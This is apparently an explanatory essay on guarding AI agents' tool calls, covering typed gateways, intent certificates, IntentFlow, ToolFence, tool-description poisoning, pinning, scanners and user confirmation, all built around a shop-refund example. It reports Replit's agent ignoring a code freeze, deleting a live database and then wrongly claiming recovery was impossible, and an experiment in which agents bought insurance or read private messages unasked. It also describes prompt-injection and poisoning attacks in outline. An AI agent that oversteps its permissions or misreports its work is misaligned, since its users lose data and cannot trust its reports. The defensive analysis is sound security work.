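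Stronger models break fewer rules without a gate, so a gate has less to prevent. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 6.8% of AgentDojo's attacks without any defence, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. The relative reduction is nearly as large as with GPT-4o, but Progent stops only about 6 more attacks per 100 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 39 with GPT-4o.

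A low attack success rate on an old benchmark can be misleading, however. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a selection of existing attacks all failed against a recent model with no defence, while newly written ones succeeded 17.5% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. In 43 of 250 runs, it still attempted calls that the gates rejected. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but they haven't repeated this test, and the true gain could be close to zero. On three tasks, the gates made GPT-5.2 do worse, which suggests that rules chosen for one model can block useful work by another.

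The agents in the four gate studies were well behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the gain today is uncertain. The guarantee holds for any model, but a rule that refuses legitimate work will refuse it from a better model too. The shop's $500 limit is worth keeping with any model, because few customers need a larger refund and a supervisor can handle those who do. A rule that blocks most of an agent's ordinary work, as NOMOS's did on Slack, is much harder to justify for a model that rarely follows planted instructions, unless a single successful attack would be very damaging.

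## What does a tool's interface leave out?

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle placed two orders last week, A-1001 for the kettle and A-1002 for a toaster. The customer asks for $40 back on the kettle, but the model mixes up the order numbers and proposes `process_refund("A-1002", 40, "Arrived cracked")`. The order number has the right form, the amount is under $500 and the agent may issue refunds, so the shop refunds $40 on the toaster order. Even a refund service that looks up who placed the order would not catch the mistake, because both orders belong to the same customer.

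If the toaster had instead arrived cracked and the customer had asked for $40 back for that reason, an agent that made no mistake would have proposed exactly the same call.

### Two requests, one call

These two cases are enough to show that no check on the call alone can always be right:

1. A check turns its inputs into a decision to allow or deny.
2. The two requests lead to the same call, so the check gets the same inputs in both cases.
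3. It therefore makes the same decision in both.
4. The customer authorised the call in one case but not in the other, so the right decisions differ.
5. The check is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

The argument applies however the check works, whether it is a JSON Schema, a Cedar policy or a language model that reads only the call. Deciding at random doesn't help. If the check allows this call with probability *p*, it blocks the legitimate refund with probability 1 − *p* and allows the mistaken one with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

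Such a check can at best choose the rarer or less harmful mistake. If 99 out of every 100 calls like this one match what the customer asked for, a gateway that allows them all is wrong 1% of the time, and no other check on the same inputs is wrong less often. The shop can probably accept that error rate for $40 refunds. For a tool that deletes customer accounts, the shop might prefer to hold every call until someone who has read the conversation confirms it.

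*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates the same gap with a delete tool. A user asks an agent to delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate, but the agent's call names rec-124. If the agent has permission to delete both, a permission check lets the call through. An agent's permissions have to cover every task the organisation might give it, so they are much broader than any one request justifies.

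A better check needs more information from a source other than the model. Adding a `customer_request` argument to the refund tool, for the gateway to compare with the order number, wouldn't provide that, because the model would write the argument too. A model that had confused the two orders would probably describe a cracked toaster, and a model following a planted instruction would write whatever made the call look right.

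### Why the agent makes the call

Suppose the shop has a tool called `get_address(order_id)`, which the agent needs to send a replacement kettle. If the agent follows an instruction in a planted review to get a customer's address, it calls the same tool with the same argument. The gateway can't distinguish the two calls because their purpose is in the conversation, which it has no access to.

Some older access-control systems require users to declare a purpose. A hospital might let a doctor open a patient's record for treatment but not for research, and require the doctor to declare which. This works reasonably well because the hospital can discipline a doctor who lies. Zhu and Wang's comparison of access-control methods lists the declared purpose as what such systems authorise. For an agent's call, the model would supply the declared purpose.

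It is also hard to grant an agent the right tools when the purpose is missing. In another of Zhu and Wang's examples, an organisation gives its agent permission to read records and to export them in bulk, because each is needed for some jobs. A user then asks for a summary of the current period's records. The request doesn't require an export, but the agent's credentials would still allow one. Zhu and Wang's system is one of several that try to give the gateway a checkable record of the user's request.

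### What a string can hold

Many tools take arguments that are much harder to restrict than an amount or an order number. For example, the Model Context Protocol specification includes a tool called `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument is a plain string containing a command in SQL, the standard language for databases. The interface lists this as one operation, but the string can hold any SQL command, including one that looks up a single order or one that deletes all of the shop's orders.

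A gateway can recover part of what the type leaves out by parsing the string. Take this query:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed < '2020-01-01'`

A SQL parser would identify the action (delete), the table (orders) and the condition (placed before 2020). A policy could then check these like ordinary arguments. It could forbid all deletions, forbid only deletions without a condition, or allow queries only on the product table.

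Parsing can't show whether the query would delete no orders or nearly all of them, because that depends on what is in the table. A query that appears only to read data can also call a stored function that changes it. The gateway has to parse the query exactly as the database will, which is difficult because SQL has many dialects. If they parse the end of a comment differently, the gateway may approve one command and the database may run another. Giving the tool a read-only database account would be a better way for the shop to stop deletions.

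Shell commands are even harder to check. The command `sh cleanup.sh` is easy to parse, but its effect depends on the contents of a file, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. A gateway that also read the file still couldn't always predict the effect. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every possible script, whether that script will ever do a particular thing, such as delete an order. A gateway can still approve only the scripts it recognises as harmless, but it will then refuse many other harmless ones.

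An ordinary message to a person has no formal grammar to parse. If an agent sends "We have refunded your $40" through `send_reply(body: string)`, the message is misleading unless the refund went through. A filter can search the body for things with a recognisable form, such as card numbers, but it can't tell from the body whether the shop has agreed to what the message promises.

#### Data that becomes a command

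A string can also turn into a command by accident inside the tool. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, a practitioner's account, looks at thirty security flaws recorded in MCP software during the first sixty days of 2026. Thirteen came from tools that passed a caller's input to a shell or to another program that executes text. In one pattern it shows, a tool builds a shell command by pasting in a username, so a "username" containing the right punctuation starts a second command. Developers trusted the arguments because they arrived as typed JSON, but the schema covered only their structure.

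Stricter types can largely fix this. If the schema allowed only letters and digits in a username, the punctuation would make the call malformed. InfoQ's remedy is in the tool's code, which should pass the username to the operating system as a separate argument so that no shell interprets it. This works because a username is never supposed to be a command, so it doesn't help with `execute_sql` or `run_command`, which are meant to run the caller's text.

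### What is true when the call arrives

Whether a refund is right also depends on facts about the order. The customer may have already returned the kettle, or the shop may have paid the $40 yesterday. The call doesn't include those facts, but the shop's records do. The database gates that Reddy and colleagues tested show that a check can look them up, and this omission is the easiest to repair when the fact is already in a database.

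The answer can go out of date, though. If two agents handle the same complaint at once, a gateway may find no earlier refund for either and allow both. The refund service can avoid this by checking and paying in a single database transaction, so that the second request has to wait and its check then finds the first refund. A gateway in front of the service can't do that by itself, because the record may change between the gateway's check and the payment.

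Other facts are not in any database. In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, its team had spent nine days building an app by telling the agent in plain English what they wanted. They had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated the instruction in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. After some queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that removed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

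The agent then wrongly told the team that it had destroyed every earlier version and that recovery was impossible, but the team recovered the data. Nolan (2025) reported the deletion and the response from Replit's chief executive for Fortune in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*.

Those commands would have reached a typed gateway as valid database commands from an agent whose job included changing the database. They were wrong because the team had declared a freeze and the database was the live one. Even SaaStr's team didn't know the database was live, since they had never imagined that the development version of their app shared a database with the real one.

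Replit dealt with the second fact by separating the databases. SaaStr writes that within 72 hours the company announced that its agent would by default work only on a development copy. Replit's current documentation describes a separate production database for each published app. Separating the databases is better than telling a gateway which one is live, because an agent with no access to the live data doesn't need to know which database it is using.

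The freeze was harder to enforce. The team's eleven warnings all went to the model, which could ignore them. Replit added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything, but SaaStr doubted that this would truly enforce a freeze. A gateway could enforce at least part of one if a person switched the freeze on outside the conversation and a rule then blocked every tool that changes code or data until it was switched off.

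Facts like these matter more as agents take more actions with outside effects. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published MCP tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use.

### What the tool really does

So far, the shop's tools have done only what their names describe. But `process_refund` could pay the refund and also add the customer to a marketing list without any change to its schema. Neither the model nor a gateway that receives only messages can read the code behind a tool.

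Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tools differ from their descriptions. They treat a tool as a pair, (*D*, *C*). *D* is everything the model can see, which means the name, the schema and the English description, and *C* is the code. They write Φ for what the tool is for and Ψ for its effects on the world around it. A tool is inconsistent if

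`Φ_claimed ≠ Φ_actual  or  Ψ_actual ⊈ Ψ_claimed`

A tool's function therefore has to match its description exactly, but its effects only have to be among those disclosed there. A tool whose description says it may write a log file is still consistent if it never writes one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the possible mismatches with variations on a file-search tool.

| Mismatch | Description | What the code does |
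|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Different function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Vague function | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Undeclared cost | Search local files by name | First indexes the whole disk |
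| Undeclared change | Search local files by name | Opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Undeclared disclosure | Search local files by name | Uploads the search text |

Five of the seven tools have the same description. An agent could also call each of the five with the same single argument, a file name, and a type check would accept every call.

Descriptions didn't match the code in 9.93% of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, or about 1,900 tools. This figure is an estimate, because a language model made the judgements. Such models tend to agree with whatever a question implies, so the software prompted it once to check whether the description matched the code and once to check whether it didn't, then used a further round to settle disagreements. The figure also doesn't measure how many tools are dangerous. The most common fault was overclaiming, where a description promises more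 than the code does, which is more likely to waste an agent's time than to leak anything. A small share of servers accounted for most of the faulty tools. Many mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as a developer who updated the code and forgot the description.

A schema also can't show whether a tool's reply is true. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool declare an output schema and requires the server to return structured results that fit it. A payment tool's result with the status "paid" and the amount 40 fits the schema whether or not any money moved.

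#### Hints about effects

MCP does let a tool's author declare its effects, through optional labels called annotations. The four that concern behaviour indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If the author omits them, a client should assume the worst on all four. Many servers do omit them, according to a March post on annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026), and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

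The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification warns clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in MCP's C# SDK documentation, goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. When the maintainers were designing annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust.

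According to the post, annotations help when the client has other reasons to trust the server, but those from an unknown server are informative at best. A company can, for example, let its own read-only tools run without confirmation and ask a person before running any destructive one.

Even an honest label describes the tool, not the individual call. `execute_sql` is read-only with one string and destructive with another, so its author has to label it destructive, and users then see a confirmation request for every harmless lookup. Model Context Protocol lists a draft proposal for preflight checks before a call and an open question about whether annotations should be able to vary between calls. Either could give more precise information about a call, but if that information comes from the tool's own server, a dishonest server can still falsify it.

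### Descriptions that steer the model

The model reads each tool's description, so whoever writes the description can try to give the model instructions. Invariant Labs, a security company, named this tool poisoning. A poisoned description can cause harm through a different tool. For example, a currency converter's description could contain instructions for handling refunds. If the model followed them, it would make the harmful call to the shop's genuine refund tool, with valid arguments. Even the strictest gateway rules for the converter would not stop that call.

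*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested this across 12 frameworks (software for building agents), 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, but the successes varied in severity. In about two-thirds of them, the evidence was that the agent had sent the call the attacker wanted, while in 12.1% a secret verifiably reached the attacker. An audit of the code found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any of the frameworks.

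A more capable model may not solve the problem. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, tested 20 agent set-ups on 1,348 malicious cases built on 353 real tools. Most of the set-ups failed, and the more capable models were often easier to exploit, possibly because they are better at following instructions, including those in a tool's description.

Poisoned descriptions seem to have been rare in public. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six among the suspicious descriptions in one large registry, mcp.so, and four of those were demonstrations. A more realistic worry for the shop may be a tool that becomes harmful after somebody has approved it. MCP lets a server change its list of tools, and the server can notify clients when it does. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a tool, disclosed by Invariant Labs, that appeared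 to supply a fact of the day but had been altered to send the user's chat history to an attacker. MCP did not require signed versions or a record of changes, which would have shown the alteration.

### Pinning, reviewing and scanning

The usual way to handle changed definitions is to pin them. In the version InfoQ describes, when the shop first registers a server, the gateway puts the server's tool names, descriptions and parameter schemas into a standard order and computes a fingerprint of the result. It recomputes the fingerprint whenever the server reconnects or updates. If the fingerprint has changed, a program compares the old and new definitions, approves cosmetic changes and holds the rest for a person to review. InfoQ recommends approving cosmetic changes automatically because people who have to review every trivial edit soon start approving everything.

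InfoQ rates pinning as the most laborious of the controls it recommends, since every substantive legitimate upgrade needs a new approval. The sorting step is also a weak point, because a program that looks mainly at schemas might approve a change from "in whole dollars" to "in cents" as cosmetic, even though it would alter the amounts the agent sends. The shop should send every change of description to a person, however small. If it relies on annotations, the fingerprint needs to include them too.

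InfoQ also overstates what pinning can do. It presents the method as a way to stop tools whose meaning has drifted since their approval, but the fingerprint covers only the definition. The owner of a remote server can change the code behind `process_refund` without changing the definition. If the shop runs the server itself, it can pin the code as well. Pinning also doesn't protect against a description that was poisoned from the start.

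Someone therefore has to examine a tool before the shop approves it. Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of MCP servers, relies on vetted ones, and recommends putting every remote server behind its gateway. Such a catalogue keeps out servers that nobody has reviewed, but any further protection depends on what the reviewers check.

Scanners automate part of the review. The ones surveyed in *MCP-DPT* (2026) mostly look for hidden instructions in a tool's description, changed definitions, and tools that interfere with other tools. Five security tools compared in *MCP-38* (2026) together covered at most 18 of its 38 kinds of threat. Crude attacks are easy to catch by searching for telltale words, but in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) no detector caught more than 6.36% of carefully worded deceptive descriptions, and one detector flagged every harmless description as malicious. A tool's description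 consists largely of instructions for using the tool, so a detector that looks for instructions will find them in harmless descriptions too.

A scanner that reads only descriptions can't catch a malicious tool whose description looks harmless. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested this with eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones derived from real projects. The malicious tools kept their original descriptions and still did their advertised jobs. The study applied the same rules at each stage, with more evidence each time, and counted how many tools the rules classified correctly.

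| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Also the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Also its effects in a test environment | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Also its source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance. Watching the tools run helped a great deal. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also led the rules to reject two harmless ones that had powerful abilities for good reasons, such as a program for controlling a terminal. The test was small, and "correct" overstates how well the rules did, because they put restrictions on all eight harmless tools in the second and third rows. A tool that misbehaves only in circumstances the testers didn't try would have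 passed the third stage.

Another approach is to replace the author's description with one generated from the tool's code. *Weighing the Envelope* mentions a system called TRUSTDESC that does this. It could remove both poisoned text and honest mistakes, but it requires the code, which the owner of a remote server may not share.

None of these methods makes a tool behave as declared. The intent checks that Zhu and Wang propose guarantee that a call stays within the user's request only if the tool's real effect never exceeds the effect the gateway expects, and their threat model excludes dishonest tools. For a firm guarantee about effects, the maintainers' post on annotations recommends network controls or sandboxing, which means running the tool where it can reach only what it needs. If the shop's currency converter can contact only the exchange-rate service, it can't send chat histories anywhere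 else, whatever its description or code contains. But the refund tool has to reach the payment service, and a sandbox that lets it pay $40 on A-1001 also lets it pay $40 on A-1002.

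## Can the user's intent be written down and checked?

A gateway could distinguish a $40 refund on A-1001 from one on A-1002 if it had a record of the customer's request that the agent's model hadn't written. The shop can build such a record into a tool in advance, or have software write one for each request and compare it with the calls that follow.

### Fixing an argument in advance

Civic, which sells a tool gateway, reports that one of its own developers built an agent that read the developer's email every hour and sent a digest by private message on Slack. The prompt specified a private message, but on one run the agent looked up the company's general channel and posted the digest there, where the whole company could read it.

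The developer replaced Slack's `send_message` tool with `send_dm_to_dan`. The gateway fills in the channel, and the model supplies only the text. A firmer instruction might have worked most of the time, but now the model can't choose the channel. An instruction planted in an email couldn't redirect the digest, although it could still change what the digest says.

Civic did the same with a database. Instead of `execute_sql`, the agent has `lookup_user_activity(user_id)`, and the gateway passes the ID to a query the developer wrote beforehand. This removes most of the danger of letting the agent write arbitrary SQL, as long as the gateway doesn't paste the ID directly into the query's text. InfoQ found the same mistake with usernames in shell commands.

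This method requires someone to know the right value before the agent starts. The digest always goes to the same person, but each refund concerns a different order. If customers open the chat from an order's page, the shop's website already knows the order number, so the gateway could offer a tool called `refund_this_order(amount, reason)` and no language model would have to choose the order. If a customer instead sends an email about two orders, the shop doesn't know in advance which one to refund.

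### Intent certificates

For requests in free text, Zhu and Wang propose an intent certificate, a short-lived record on the server of what the current request justifies. They don't try to capture what the user privately wants. Instead, they define intent in terms that a program can work with:

- Expressed intent is the request as the user wrote it.
- Inferred intent is a classifier's or parser's interpretation of the request.
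- Authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that the agent's standing permissions also allow.

If the customer had asked for $600 back on the kettle, the classifier should infer a $600 refund, but the shop's limit would cap the authorised part at $500.

A certificate can only remove permissions. Zhu and Wang write this rule as

`P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)`

where *u* is the user's request, *a* is the application making the calls, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The gateway first works out what the standing policy allows and then removes whatever the certificate doesn't cover. Even a badly mistaken certificate can't give the agent a tool that the shop has withheld.

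#### One request, step by step

In this design, the gateway accepts only the customer's authenticated message as evidence of intent. Web pages, attachments, tool results and the agent's own earlier replies can influence the agent's plan, but they can't add anything to the certificate. For the cracked kettle, a simplified certificate might look like this:

```json
{
  "requestHash": "sha256:...",
  "intentClasses": ["read", "create"],
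  "resourceBounds": { "order_id": ["A-1001"] },
  "effectBounds": { "maxAmount": 40 },
  "confidence": 0.9,
  "reviewMode": "draft",
  "expiresAt": "2026-12-05T14:35:00Z"
}
```

The classes come from a list of ten, which also includes deleting, exporting and "unknown". "Create" is the closest match for a refund. The hash ties the certificate to the exact message. The full design also ties the certificate to the user, the session and the current versions of the policy and tool list, so nobody can reuse it for another request.

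The gateway then filters the tool list. It keeps `process_refund` and the order lookup tool, and hides any tool that deletes or exports records.

The agent then proposes a call, and the gateway compares its arguments with the certificate. A refund on A-1002 fails because the certificate names only A-1001. The planted $480 refund on B-2002 fails on both the order and the amount. In either case the gateway refuses or asks the customer to clarify. A $40 refund on A-1001 passes, but the gateway may still save it as a draft for a person to approve, depending on the risk and the classifier's confidence.

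Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, Zhu and Wang issue one certificate for the search and, after the user has chosen, a second for the deletion. A single broad certificate would let the agent delete a record before the user had chosen.

#### What happened in 306 trials

Zhu and Wang tested the whole process with three open models, which wrote the certificates and proposed the calls. Each model attempted 34 synthetic tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials: 108 with legitimate requests and 198 with attacks or ambiguous requests.

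No unsafe action ran to completion, but in 40 of the 198 attack or ambiguous trials, the gateway accepted a draft of an action that went beyond the request. This happened in 9% of these trials with Llama 3.3 70B, 24% with GPT-OSS-120B and 27% with Qwen3-Next-80B. A draft does nothing until somebody approves it, but it puts the attacker's action in a reviewer's queue beside ordinary work.

There were no unsafe executions, but none of the 108 legitimate tasks ran to completion either. Thirty-six ended as drafts, and most of the others failed because the model produced a malformed call. In a separate test with 176 scripted tasks, the gateway without certificates also had no unsafe executions, because it already held back risky actions for review. The trials therefore don't show that certificates prevented any unsafe execution.

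Of the 40 unsafe drafts, 24 were for a larger amount than the user had requested. The models had recognised that the user wanted to create something, but their certificates omitted the limits or set them too loosely. In a separate test of certificate writing, the same models identified the type of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact resources only 18% to 58% of the time. A certificate that permits a refund without specifying the order or the amount restricts an agent little more than a list of allowed tools does.

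After seeing these failures, Zhu and Wang wrote stricter code that puts amounts and resource names into a standard form and rejects calls that the certificate doesn't clearly cover. Applied to the recorded trials, the code removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. Because they designed it around those failures, it might do worse on new ones.

### Checking each argument against the request

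*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) focuses on authority-bearing arguments, such as a recipient or a file path, which determine whom or what a tool call reaches. Its system, IntentFlow, compares each of these arguments with the user's request and checks its provenance, the record of where the value came from.

Many defences against prompt injection check only where a value came from. If an agent copies an attacker's address from a web page into an email, such a check blocks the call because the source is untrusted. But suppose a user asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager" and it picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The check passes because the directory is trusted, although the user never authorised that recipient. Ameur and colleagues call such a value trusted but unauthorised. The toaster's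 order number is another example, because the agent got it from the shop's own records.

They therefore define a safe argument in two parts. An argument *a* with value *v* is safe, given the intent *I* and the provenance policy *P*, if and only if

`IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)`

The first part requires the user to have authorised this value for this argument. The second requires the value to come from a source that the policy accepts for arguments of that role. The algorithm applies the definition as follows:

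1. A language model reads the request and fills in an intent contract, which lists the action and the expected recipient, path, participants and so on.
2. The software labels each retrieved document as trusted or injected.
3. For each argument in a proposed call, the software looks up its role and puts its value into a standard form, for example by replacing lookalike characters.
4. It traces the value to the request, an internal document, an injected document, a mixture or an unknown source.
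5. It compares the value with the contract and the provenance policy, and chooses to allow, rewrite, confirm or block.
6. If any argument is blocked, the whole call is blocked. Otherwise, the most restrictive result applies.

A hand-written directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. IntentFlow also fingerprints each approved call and checks the fingerprint just before the tool runs, so the arguments cannot change after approval.

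#### What intent adds to provenance

In the main test, each of 200 synthetic attacks corrupted one argument of a call. Every version in the table below let through all 200 of the attacks' harmless counterparts.

| What the software checked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Provenance alone | 50.5% |
| Intent alone | 37.0% |
| Intent and provenance | 24.0% |
| Both, plus SQL checks, known endpoints and stricter defaults | 12.0% |

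With the full version, none of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments succeeded. The 24 attacks that succeeded all changed a content field, such as an email's subject or the text of a file. An attacker could still put a phishing link in a message to the intended recipient. The 12.0% depends on the benchmark's mix of attacks, only 32 of which targeted content.

The benefit of checking intent is clearest in a separate set of 50 attacks that used trusted but unauthorised values. Checking provenance alone let all 50 through, while IntentFlow blocked all 50 and completed all 50 harmless tasks. A check modelled on CaMeL, a system that tracks values through an agent's whole plan, also blocked every attack. But it accepted only values that appeared word for word in the request, so it rejected 16 harmless tasks in which the user had referred to a person or service by another name.

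IntentFlow had the same kind of trouble when it couldn't identify which endpoint (the network address of a service) the user meant. In a test of this, it completed only 14 of 30 harmless tasks (46.7%). Referring the unresolved cases to the user raised this to 28 (93.3%), assuming users always answer correctly.

For all these results, the benchmark supplied the correct intent for every task and marked which documents contained injected text. A real gateway would have to infer both. The tests therefore measure how well IntentFlow compares a call with a correct record, not how often it could produce one. Ameur and colleagues reran the 400 main tasks with GPT-4o-mini extracting the intent, and every decision stayed the same, but they note that these tasks may be too easy to expose extraction errors.

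They also labelled each argument's role by hand. When their software inferred the roles for tools from six outside services, it missed 26% of the authority-bearing arguments, which would then have skipped the strict check.

### When the user names a source instead of a value

Users often leave a value for the agent to find, such as the account number on a bill. NOMOS blocked a legitimate payment that relied on such a value, and IntentFlow's contract would also block it or refer it to the user.

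Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, handle this case by recording where a value must come from. As in Progent, a language model first turns the request into a list of permissions. It sees only the request and tool definitions that the operator has reviewed. Each permission treats an argument in one of these ways:

- The argument must equal a value in the request or in a trusted record.
- It must come from a particular field in the result of a particular tool.
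- The agent may choose it freely, because it doesn't affect whom or what the call reaches.

If a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, the permission allows one payment of $100, to a recipient taken from that bill. An ordinary program checks every tool call against this permission. It rejects an account number that came from an email, but it accepts an attacker's account number if the attacker wrote the bill.

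The first list of permissions may omit a step the task turns out to need. A separate language model can then grant another permission. It reviews the request and the type of permission but not the proposed values, which the ordinary program still checks afterwards. Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent and a benchmark that mixes planted instructions with false memories.

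| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without checks on argument values | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without later grants | 4.8% | 35.8% |

The value checks provide most of the security. Without later grants, the agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence, which suggests that a record written only at the start is often too narrow.

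ToolFence cut attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero with Qwen3-max as the agent, while the completion rate for tasks with no attack fell by 2 points. This is better evidence than IntentFlow's that a model can turn requests into usable records, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the permissions during the test.

Long attacks, which spread their instructions over several emails, files and calendar entries, still succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues attribute some of these failures to permissions granted later. If a malicious step looks necessary for the task, the reviewing model may grant an overly broad permission.

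In another of their tests, all five wrongly accepted calls came from one task, in which the user's own request described the attacker's account as belonging to a "new landlord". Comparing the call with the request can't catch this, because the account is in the request.

### If a model misreads the request

All of these methods except fixed-argument tools need a language model to interpret the request. One objection is that the shop added a gateway because it couldn't rely on one model to do what the customer asked, and the gateway now relies on another model to record the request.

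The second model has an easier job because it reads the customer's message and never sees the planted review, so the attacker can't write instructions to it. This is a real improvement, but the model can still make ordinary mistakes, and attackers can exploit them. In Zhu and Wang's trials, the inflated amounts got through because the certificates were loose enough to allow them.

The user's message can't always be trusted, either. People paste emails and web pages into their requests, and an attacker may have written the pasted text. A customer can also lie about a kettle, and the certificate will accurately record the false claim, so the shop still needs its order records and refund limit.

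A certificate that can only narrow the agent's permissions can, at worst, leave them unchanged or block legitimate work. This protection weakens if the shop starts to rely on it. A manager who sees certificates working well might raise the agent's limit to $5,000, and then one overly permissive certificate could cost ten times as much. ToolFence also departs from the narrowing rule by letting a model add permissions while the agent is working.

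A user could also check the record before the agent starts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this as a way to avoid trusting a model's interpretation, but notes that nobody has settled how to make the record both precise enough for a program and clear enough for a non-expert. For the kettle, "refund up to $40 on order A-1001" meets both requirements. SaaStr's team spent nine days telling an agent how to build an app, and it is hard to imagine a sentence that would have covered that work.

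### Asking the user to confirm

Confirmation helps only if people read what they approve. After many prompts they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than a considered preference.

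Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, a user who rejects 5% of dangerous commands provides almost no protection. The classifier can also make mistakes, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

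People don't reliably spot smaller oversteps either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

| How the agent got permission | Extra actions blocked |
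|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules in advance | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model sent all seven extra actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. In the third group, participants could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions that reached them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the help. But a gateway shouldn't treat each approval as proof of the original intent, because these people were accepting suggestions they hadn't asked for.

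#### What the prompt should show

People can't judge an action from a permission prompt that doesn't show its effect, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that uninformative prompts like this help push users towards approving everything automatically.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested better prompts on 80 people, each of whom judged six harmless and six unsafe actions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it proposes to send contains raw invoice rows. The most detailed prompt quoted the user's restriction, listed the exact action and stated what the action and the earlier steps would do together.

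| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original request and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Much of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even the best prompt took twice as long to judge as the short description. Nobody in the study made more than 12 scored decisions, so the results don't show how well these prompts would work after an hour of work.

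These approval rates cast doubt on IntentFlow's assumption of a perfect user. When IntentFlow could ask for confirmation, it asked the user about 40 of the 50 trusted but unauthorised values, and the test counted all 40 as blocked. If users approved them at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, between 10 and 22 would get through.

It therefore makes sense to ask fewer questions and put more into each one. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though plans may just contain more to object to. The shop could ask the customer once, before it pays, whether to refund $40 for a toaster on order A-1002. A customer who had complained about a kettle would have a good reason to read the question, which is only one line long.

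## What does a call-by-call check miss across several calls?

The shop's policy allows refunds of up to $500 each. Suppose an attacker plants text that gets the support agent to refund $450 on each of twelve orders. Every call has the right types, a real order number and an amount below the limit, so the gateway allows all twelve and the shop pays out $5,400. A lower limit would only raise the number of calls the attacker needs to take the same amount. Cedar rules can't add up the refunds, because Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones.

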